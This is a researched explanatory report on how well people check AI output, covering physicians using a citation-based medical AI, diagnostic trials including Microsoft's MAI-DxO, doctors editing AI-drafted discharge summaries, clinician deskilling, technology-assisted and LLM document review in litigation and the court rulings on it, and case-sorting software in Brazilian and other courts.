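The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer. CORA gave no explanation for its choice beyond the passages.

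The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the question. The counts suggest that little of it did. All 110 corrections came on questions that CORA got right. In another 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong, and no physician found the right answer on reconsidering. Those questions were probably harder, but if a second look helped much, physicians should have corrected a few of their answers.

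An average gain can hide a tool that leads people astray when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and Chanda and colleagues measured it with two rates, both limited to decisions where advice could make a difference:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, among those where the physician was wrong and the AI was right.
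- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the physician kept their own answer, among those where the physician was right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, while someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well. On a looser version of the same calculation, the Nigerian health workers did hardly better than a coin weighted towards "no".

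### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The two rates look very different once the decisions are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

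The physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when nothing seemed to support it. When CORA was right and a citation seemed to support its answer, they switched 77% of the time. Half of CORA's wrong answers looked supported to the physician judging them.

Chanda and colleagues think the usual problem is a passage that covers the right disease or drug but lacks the fact needed to settle the question. They call this more dangerous than an answer with no support, because the passage makes the answer look checked. They would like tools to warn the doctor when the search went badly and to mark whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

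Still, the physicians were reasonable to treat a citation as a useful clue. CORA's answers were wrong about 8% of the time when they seemed supported and about 27% of the time when they didn't. When the physician and CORA disagreed, one of them was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases. Switching to CORA's answer was therefore usually the better choice, even though it led physicians to abandon 15 correct answers. A doctor who wanted to avoid those losses would need to read the cited passages better, because simply trusting them less would lose more right answers than it saved.

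It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the switching. The researchers did not vary the citations at random; they asked physicians for a rating after showing them CORA's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own choice may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people said they trusted an AI's answers more with citations, even randomly chosen ones. This suggests a causal effect, but the participants were not experts and reported only their trust in the answers. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and a visual explanation of the advice did not undo the harm.

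The numbers in the bottom row are small. For 8 of 23, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%, and for 23 of 25, from 79% to 100%. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Some of the answer keys may also be out of date. Most of the questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, while CORA's guidelines are European and may be more recent than some of the questions. If a guideline supported CORA's answer and the key was out of date, the study would count a sensible change of mind as a harmful one. A few such questions would be enough to shift a result based on 23 decisions.

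In some respects, AI answers were easier to judge in the test than they would be in a clinic. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could go on, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Few busy doctors will read the sources that carefully. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not its source's reputation. Doctors may be even more likely to accept a wrong answer when it cites a guideline they know.

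### The doctor with CORA against CORA alone

Most of the damage in the study came from good advice that physicians turned down. The published counts are enough to work out how often each party was right before the physicians saw CORA's answer:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA alone was wrong on 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), and the physicians alone were wrong on 215 (29.2%). When the physicians made the final decision with CORA's help, they were wrong on 128 (17.4%), so they did much better than they did alone but still worse than CORA.

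Those 128 errors are of the two kinds in the sum given at the start. In 61 decisions, CORA was wrong and the physician's final answer was also wrong. In the other 67, CORA was right and the physician overruled it. (In six of those 67, the physician had first given the same right answer as CORA and then changed it, perhaps by mistake.) The physicians therefore corrected about a third of CORA's errors and overturned about a tenth of its correct answers. Because CORA was right seven times out of eight, they overturned more correct answers than they corrected wrong ones.

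Physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one only 17 times, but kept a wrong answer when CORA's was right 61 times. They were most likely to keep their own answer when no citation seemed to support CORA's. Even then, when the two disagreed and one was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. The physicians could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate CORA was or whether their choices were correct. Penda's clinicians in Kenya also left much sound advice unused.

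The physicians and CORA also tended to be wrong on the same decisions. Both were wrong in 44 decisions, 1.6 times the roughly 27 expected if their errors had been independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest a hospital might set a limit of 1.2 for this ratio.

The researchers used Llama 4 Scout because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data on site. It was already well behind the best models when the physicians used it. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, which, as in the earlier example, makes the doctor's check harder to justify. If the AI were wrong on only 7% of questions, as GPT-5 was with CORA's search, and the physicians still caught a third of its errors and overturned a tenth of its correct answers, about 14% of their final answers would be wrong, twice as many as with the AI alone.

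However, these were exam questions that included every relevant fact and listed the right answer among the options. In practice, a dermatologist normally has to gather some of those facts by examining the skin.

### What other trials found

The trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result. Physicians did better with the AI's analysis than without it, whether they saw it before or after answering, but they did no better than the AI alone.

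Among physicians who answered each case before getting the AI's help and again afterward, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That ratio of about four to one is close to CORA's, with 110 improvements and 23 setbacks. The AI helped mainly by improving the worst answers.

Physicians who got the AI's advice first spent about ten and a half minutes on a case, compared with eleven and a half in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes before the doctor has formed a view. If so, giving the AI's advice first will work well as long as the AI is usually right, as it was in this trial.

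Almost every physician in the trial (96–97%) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. For those who answered first, some of that confidence came from seeing their own answers repeated, since the AI had often copied them. The model also made errors of its own. In one case it described a temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever, though the usual cut-off is 100.4 °F. A physician pointed this out, and the model agreed at once. The error was easy to catch because the case description included the temperature.

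Trials now often find that an AI scores higher than the doctor using it, though not always. Bokov and colleagues describe two earlier randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone did very well. In the other, on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took more time, and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that a human with AI did not always beat AI alone. They consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

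### Microsoft's simulated patients

The widest gap so far between an AI and physicians comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has to work up a case from the beginning. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, orders tests based on what it learns, and revises its ideas as results come in. A panel of AI-simulated clinical experts debates each step.

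*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, introduced the test, which is called SDBench. The doctor or AI starts from a short summary and must request everything else from a separate model, which holds the case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Each medical test has a price, so the researchers can see who orders too many.

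EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set, of more ordinary emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of the system still scored 81% on the complex cases.

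Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, fairly objected that the 21 generalist physicians in the earlier version of the study, who scored 20%, had to work without textbooks or colleagues, as no doctor does. The *Science* paper partly addresses this. Giving physicians textbooks and the internet raised their score by 14 points, but most of the gap remained. They still had no colleagues to consult, and a generalist would normally refer such cases to a specialist. That objection applies less to the emergency cases, where the gap was 33 points.

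If scores like these held up in a hospital, it would be hard for a physician to know when to overrule the system. Suppose the physician and MAI-DxO each diagnosed 100 of the complex cases, and their errors were independent. Only MAI-DxO would be right in about 53 cases and only the physician in about 6, so a physician who insisted on their own diagnosis in those cases would be wrong roughly nine times out of ten. Reviewing a diagnosis is easier than coming up with one, though, and a physician might well recognise a right answer that they would never have thought of. The published scores don't show how often this would happen, because the physicians and the AI worked separately.

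Simulated cases leave out a lot of what doctors do. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that older tests were unrealistic because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." SDBench improves on this by making the AI ask for information, but the AI still receives tidy written findings. Another clinician has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. The simulation also leaves out patients who forget when the pain began, play down their drinking or tell the nurse a different story.

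The complex cases also appeared in a journal because they were unusual and someone had solved them. A test made up of such cases favors systems that tend to suggest rare diseases, and can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose one in a patient with a cold. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs train on large amounts of text that includes written cases, so the format may suit them. A correct diagnosis also doesn't ensure the right treatment, and the study did not measure what would have happened to patients.

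Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the tool, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. KSL says the tool will help sort patients in the emergency waiting room. With both sets of assessments, the researchers could fill in the four-cell table that Amoei and colleagues propose.

### Whether the doctor should still decide

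Emanuel and colleagues concluded from these results, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 2026, that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than teams in which a physician has control, in five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. According to epocrates' summary of the paper, they expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030. They admit that little is ready for it, since insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician and liability rules assume that a human is supervising.

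Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue instead in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that a human must still answer for the treatment, though they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. In their view, someone has to weigh the particular patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, which AI can't do however accurate it becomes. UVA Research News describes their argument in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

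The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Emanuel and colleagues are concerned with who gets more answers right, and the trials mostly support them, at least for written cases. Parsons and Rodman's argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so no benchmark score can refute it. But if what matters is that a doctor is responsible for the choice of treatment, that doesn't justify having the same doctor second-guess a diagnosis that the AI gets right more often. In practice, though, the two decisions are hard to separate, because a doctor who chooses chemotherapy has also accepted that the patient has cancer.

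### Errors that survive a doctor's edit

Doctors also check documents that an AI has drafted, such as the summary a patient takes home from hospital. The AI isn't offering an opinion in these documents, and the doctor, who has just treated the patient, should be very well placed to spot a mistake.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in a children's emergency department that counted which mistakes doctors spotted. The researchers assigned 153 children to discharge papers made either from a standard template or from an LLM's draft that a doctor then edited, and analysed 117 of the children. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but fixed only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

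The difference makes sense, because a made-up statement about a child the doctor has just seen conflicts with what the doctor remembers, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical prose. The doctor must recall or look up the original shorthand to catch it. Penda's first AI adviser made the same kind of mistake when it expanded "FGC" as female genital circumcision, but that error was absurd enough to stand out. Expanding "MS" as multiple sclerosis when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, might not stand out.

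The doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors, even though they changed more than four-fifths of the drafts. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors edited drafts would have concluded that they were checking carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the raw drafts with the signed versions, which shows what the doctors missed.

Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in twenty. Families understood the instructions equally well in both groups.

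Other studies of AI drafts rely more on doctors' opinions. Imperial College London describes one in which 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with at most minor changes, and 70% of the clinicians'. The AI's drafts did well, but approval is a weak guarantee of accuracy because doctors can easily miss plausible errors. Wang and colleagues found that AI help improved the quality of medical documents, but that factual error rates stayed at around 26–36%.

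Editing can also remove details that belong in the document. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes with and without an LLM. On a five-point scale of completeness, their unaided notes averaged 4.03, the unedited AI drafts 4.34, and the edited drafts 4.23. The small drop after editing isn't necessarily a loss, because the physicians may have cut details they thought nobody needed.

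### Whether doctors lose skill

Relying on doctors to check an AI means assuming that they could do the job without it. A colonoscopy study suggests that they may lose this ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the live video. The doctors used it for only some procedures, so the researchers could see how they performed without it once they had grown used to it.

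In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop.

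The researchers did not randomise when the AI arrived, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not correct. Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the procedures they did with AI, also below the original 28.4%. Chance could explain that gap, but we would also expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

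If the loss of skill is real, it matters even in a hospital that never switches the AI off. The doctor is there to find polyps the software misses, but a doctor who has stopped searching the screen and waits for a marker will miss the same ones. Error overlap would then grow over the years even if the software stayed the same, and an audit done before the hospital adopted the tool would not reveal the increase.

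A better test would randomly assign some centres to get the AI later than others, and have all the doctors do a few procedures without it every month. It would also run for longer than three months, since skills might keep declining or level off. Whether skills decline or improve may depend on how people use the tool. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, the AI responds only after the clinician has written something down. Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt as the months went by, so they seem to have been learning from it.

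## Sorting documents in litigation: technology-assisted review

Since 2012, American courts have allowed parties to a lawsuit to use software to choose which of their documents lawyers read, and to leave most of the rest unread. As with the unread mammograms in the Spanish trial, relevant documents that the software wrongly excludes would otherwise go unnoticed, so lawyers read a random sample of the excluded documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed.

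Lawyers call handing over relevant documents *discovery*. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) calls it e-discovery when the documents are electronic. A single request may cover every document about whether a company could meet its financial forecasts. Employees don't sort their emails by such topics, so the company's lawyers have to collect whole mailboxes and search them. In *Da Silva Moore*, the 2012 case in which a court first approved the use of technology-assisted review software, the mailboxes held about three million emails. At the defendant's estimate of $5 per document, reading them all would have cost $15 million.

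### How the ranking learns

In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), also called predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those labels to rank the rest. The lawyers may start with a random sample, the results of a keyword search, or a single relevant document. The software is a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples. It finds features, such as particular words, that distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and gives every document a score. As lawyers read and label the highest-scoring documents, the classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again. When the lawyers find few new relevant documents, they stop and check a sample of the unread ones.

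*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that repeats this cycle until lawyers have read substantially all the relevant documents. Older systems train for a fixed number of rounds and then keep the same ranking. In both, the labels determine which documents the other side gets and also train the software.

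### Estimating what the review missed

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. *Precision* is the share of the documents it identifies as relevant that actually are relevant. A party that handed over everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Suppose reviewers read 60,000 of 1,000,000 documents and find 17,000 relevant ones. They then draw 3,000 at random from the 940,000 unread documents and find that 10 of these, or one in 300, are relevant. Lawyers call this proportion the *elusion rate*. It implies that reviewers missed about 3,130 relevant documents among the 940,000, so recall is about 17,000 / (17,000 + 3,130), or 84%.

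The weak point is the 10. Another random sample might easily have contained 7 or 14. At the usual 95% confidence, finding 10 is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 4.8 to 18.4 per sample:

| Relevant documents per 3,000 unread | Missed in total | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 1,500 | 92% |
| 10 | 3,130 | 84% |
| 18.4 | 5,770 | 75% |

If the lawyers read a sample of 12,000 unread documents and found 40 relevant ones, the range would narrow to between 80% and 88%. Even then, they would have read 72,000 documents in total instead of a million.

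The test also depends on the reviewers' labels being correct. If they recognise only two-thirds of the relevant documents they see, in both the main review and the sample, the calculation still gives a recall of 84%, but true recall is two-thirds of that, or 56%.

### Grossman and Cormack's comparison with manual review

In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, searchers using keywords believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%. This gave reason to doubt how well legal searchers could judge their own thoroughness. Many lawyers still assumed that having people read everything was the most thorough method, if a client could afford it.

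Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared manual review with TAR using results from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research event run by a US government standards agency. Teams had searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, in response to mock discovery requests. For each request, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal against labels they thought wrong, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack used those final labels to score both the reviewers' original work and the submissions of two teams:

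| Request | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and betting on it | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
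| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The TAR teams read 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but their advantage in average recall could have been due to chance.

A precision of 5% mostly reflects how rare the relevant documents were, rather than extreme carelessness. Only about 2,500 documents concerned prepaid deals. Reviewers who wrongly marked 4% of the other 834,000 as relevant would have produced more than 30,000 false positives.

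Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% were open to debate. In one of the clearly relevant documents, an employee told a colleague they would be shredding until 11 a.m.

The comparison favoured TAR because Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven teams that they expected to do best. Cormack's own university had produced four of the five submissions. The precision result held after a statistical correction for this choice, but it shows only that very good teams using software can beat ordinary manual review. It is weak evidence of what a law firm would get from an average product. People had also read every document that Cormack's team submitted, so those results came from software and human reviewers together.

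*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) argued that human lawyers are superior to the software. The law firm Sidley published a summary saying research had not shown that predictive coding is simply better than people, or that anyone should use it without people to train it and do the final review. Grossman and Cormack replied that the article contained a material error, which Keeling and colleagues denied. At least on final review, the two sides were closer than the article's title suggests, since Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study had tested software without that step in at most one of five searches.

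### The court case that made it acceptable

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations firm, MSL, of sex discrimination. MSL wanted to use predictive coding. The women's lawyers accepted the technology but objected to how MSL planned to use it. The judge, Andrew Peck, had recently published an article recommending such software. In his written opinion (Peck, 2012), he cited Grossman and Cormack's results and called the superiority of manual review a myth.

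MSL proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck refused, because nobody could yet know how many important documents ranked lower. He accepted a plan in which senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents and thousands more from keyword searches, then trained the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. They would then read another random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software had rejected. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used for training or testing, including the irrelevant ones.

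The plaintiffs complained that the plan did not say how many relevant documents in the final sample would count as failure. Peck thought it too early to decide. One "smoking gun" among the rejected documents might require more training, he wrote, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. His approach is sensible, but it leaves the standard undecided until both sides know whom it will favour. Even if the lawyers found nothing relevant in the sample of 2,399 documents, as many as 3,700 relevant ones could still remain among three million.

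A district judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012, as K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports.

### LLMs that judge documents from written instructions

An LLM can sort documents without learning from labelled examples. Lawyers write instructions describing what makes a document relevant, test them on a sample that people have reviewed, and revise them. The model then applies them to each document separately. In Relativity's aiR for Review, the model returns a category, a short reason and quotations from the document.

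In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the AI tool aiR on 1,600 documents that people had already coded in a real legal matter. Measured against that coding, aiR had 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were more mixed at identifying which issue a document concerned. Because the test treated the human coding as correct, it could not show whether the AI was better than the people.

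In June 2026, Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave published a study that tried to answer that question. It used 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer and a difficult definition of relevance. A document counted only if it bore on whether the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules. One lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, while 24 people reviewed documents ranked by Relativity's older active learning software. An expert who had seen neither result then labelled 1,000 documents chosen at random, and found 73 relevant. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, gives these results:

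| | aiR | Human team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two columns describe different tasks. aiR's selections counted without human review, while the older software's counted only if a human reviewer also marked them relevant. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same human filter to both, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the older software, a gap that could be due to chance.

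The older software missed only two of the 73 relevant documents in the sample. It sent the other 71 to reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. Producing everything the software selected would have given 97% recall, but it would have meant handing over 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, which no client would want.

The human team's quality check missed all of this. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team sampled the documents it had set aside, in the standard way, and got a recall of 100%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the mistake both kept it out of the production and taught the software that such documents were irrelevant, and the standard check could not detect this.

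It is less certain whether the 24 rejections were mistakes. Cormack and Grossman say that reviewers often disagree about relevance and that both can be reasonable. They measure agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 in earlier studies, and here it was 0.32 between the expert and the human team. In 2011, they had blamed nearly all the reviewers' misses on error, but a rule about reckless disregard leaves more room for disagreement than a request for emails about shredding.

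When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that aiR had placed in its top two categories, its overlap with the expert was 0.42, higher than the human team's. It reached 88% recall only when they also counted documents it had marked as marginal and those on which it had returned an error.

Some of the saving in hours also depends on leaving out the human check. At 29% precision, aiR would have selected about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents, most of them irrelevant by the expert's standard. Reading them all at the human team's usual pace would have taken roughly 300 hours, reducing the saving from 98% to about 70%. The team might also have thrown out many of the relevant documents that the AI had found.

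The expert also reviewed 151 documents that he had labelled irrelevant and aiR had labelled relevant, and changed 10 of his labels after seeing the AI's reasons. Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find what he had missed. Cameron replies that the AI may simply have been persuasive, since no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether its reasoning could also lead the expert to change correct labels. The doctors who used CORA did give up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But the Redgrave expert kept most of his original labels, so he was not routinely deferring to the AI.

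Cormack and Grossman also tested a cheaper alternative, a classifier trained on 2,000 of the human team's labels. It performed about as well as aiR and ran in seconds on ordinary computers, after less than an hour of preparation. It also agreed with the expert slightly more than the human team did. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, and Keeling's team designed the workflow it was testing, so a trial by someone with no stake in either would be welcome. Redgrave has kept its instructions to aiR confidential and Relativity would not give Cormack and Grossman full prices, so outsiders cannot repeat the AI review exactly or compare what the two methods cost. All these results come from one set of documents in a much-publicised scandal.

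### What courts allowed in 2026

In January 2026, lawyers writing in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) did not expect LLMs to replace much of traditional relevance review that year. By July, a federal court had let an LLM make the final decisions in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind from a federal court. Peck, who had joined the firm after retiring from the bench, helped write the analysis.

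LinkedIn, which was defending an antitrust suit, had narrowed its documents with 25 keyword searches and planned to run Relativity aiR on the 204,444 that remained. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, people would check only samples from each category. The AI's outputs would therefore take effect without a person checking each one, although LinkedIn could still correct errors before handing anything over. CDS, an e-discovery services company, finds it remarkable that the plaintiffs never challenged this arrangement, because people usually describe AI review as having a lawyer look at every document before it goes out.

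The plaintiffs instead asked the court to make LinkedIn stop the keyword filtering, run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and disclose its error rates. Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and she found that the cost of processing all 19 sets would be disproportionate. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), anyone who wants validation figures must first identify a specific gap in what the other side produced.

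That puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because the best evidence of a gap would come from sampling the documents LinkedIn has withheld, and only LinkedIn can do that. A sample of those 204,444 documents would also miss any relevant emails that the keyword searches had already removed, and keyword searches failed badly in 1985. The order did require both sides to discuss the search terms. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) says LinkedIn's sampling and validation made its use of AI defensible, but the plaintiffs did not get to see the results.

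Another judge in the same district reached a different result on 2 July, in a case involving older TAR software. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* reports that the court ordered the producing party to provide a sample. DISCO, which sells review software, identifies the case as *FTC v. Uber* and explains that the parties had not agreed on transparency rules and that there was a specific complaint about how few documents the tool had marked relevant.

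Five days later, the court in *James v. Cerebras* approved a much more detailed agreement. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026) lists its terms, which include a log of changes to the AI's instructions, a sample of the unproduced documents at 95% confidence and a maximum elusion rate of 3%.

A review can meet the 3% limit on elusion and still miss most of the relevant documents. In the example of a million documents, a review exactly at the limit would leave 28,200 relevant documents in the unread pile, and its recall would be 38%. The human team in the Redgrave study would have passed with an elusion rate just under 3%, although by the expert's labels it had missed more than a third of the relevant documents. When few documents are relevant, an agreement needs a minimum for recall as well as a maximum for elusion.

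Britain has been more cautious. ComplexDiscovery reports that in December 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, in *Gormsen v. Meta*, accepted AI as an aid to human review with rigorous checks, but neither required nor prohibited its use.

### What still needs a lawyer

Someone has to decide what counts as relevant before software can look for it. In the Enron exercise, the senior lawyer ruled that an email about a stepson's football game was relevant to the request about football and gambling, and that automatic warnings about full mailboxes were relevant to the request about destroying documents. Professional reviewers had read both requests more narrowly. With an LLM, one lawyer's misreading of a request can affect every document in the collection, so it is worth asking the other side about doubtful categories before the review begins.

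Lawyers must also find *privileged* documents, which a party may withhold. These are mainly confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Handing one over by mistake can cost the client that protection, although the Cerebras agreement guards against this. AI can suggest which documents are privileged, but Arnold & Porter advises in *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) that the supervising lawyer needs to understand how the tool works and where it fails. The lawyer should also check whether the vendor keeps client data or trains models on it, and consider whether to tell the client. The firm suggests that an older kind of classifier may be cheaper when the lawyer doesn't need a written reason for each document.

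Lawyers, not software, have to negotiate the protocol, the agreement about how each side will search and what it will disclose. Since *Schulte*, this negotiation matters more for the side requesting documents, because the court gave the plaintiffs only the disclosures that the protocol required. A lawyer who wants to see recall estimates should ask for them during the negotiation, when the other side also wants concessions.

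Finally, a lawyer must sign the response to certify, under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that it follows a reasonable inquiry. Peck wrote in 2012 that no lawyer with three million emails could honestly certify that a production was complete, and that the rule does not require it. ComplexDiscovery argues that when people read few of the documents, whether the inquiry was reasonable depends on how the lawyers wrote the instructions, took samples and recorded the results.

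A lawyer on the Redgrave human team could have signed in good faith, relying on a check that put recall at 100%. A better check is to have an expert label a random sample of the whole collection, including documents that reviewers have rejected, without seeing anyone else's labels. In the example of a million documents, about 2% are relevant, so the expert would need to read roughly 3,600 to find as many relevant ones as the Redgrave expert did. That is a small addition to the 60,000 the reviewers have already read.

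## Sorting cases inside courts: Brazil, Colombia and Germany

Some courts now use software to sort cases. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses it to match appeals to legal questions the court has already taken up, and the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart uses it to group thousands of similar lawsuits over diesel cars. Colombia's Constitutional Court built a system to help it choose which rulings on fundamental rights to review. Judges still make the rulings, but a case sorted into the wrong group may get the wrong ruling or no attention.

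### VICTOR: matching appeals to themes

Constitutional challenges to lower-court rulings in Brazil usually reach the Supreme Federal Court through an extraordinary appeal. The court hears such an appeal only if the question matters beyond the parties, a requirement called *general repercussion*. The court keeps a list of the questions it has considered, known as themes, and its ruling on a theme guides lower courts in similar cases.

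*Projeto Victor*, by Maia Filho and Junquilho, describes the court's project with the University of Brasília to build machine learning models that analyse incoming appeals and identify their themes. Specialised units in the office of the court's president handle general repercussion. *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor*, by Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas, describes VICTOR as support for sorting the appeals.

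Matching an appeal to a theme can largely determine what happens to it next. *GLARE* (2024) explains the equivalent step at the Superior Court of Justice, another of Brazil's top courts. An appeal that fits an existing theme may have to wait until the court rules on that theme, or go back to the lower court, which follows the ruling already made. Each theme is about 36 words long and can differ from another only in small details, so the GLARE software offers a short list from which a person chooses. A single suggestion would be quicker to accept, but the person would not see that another theme fitted almost as well.

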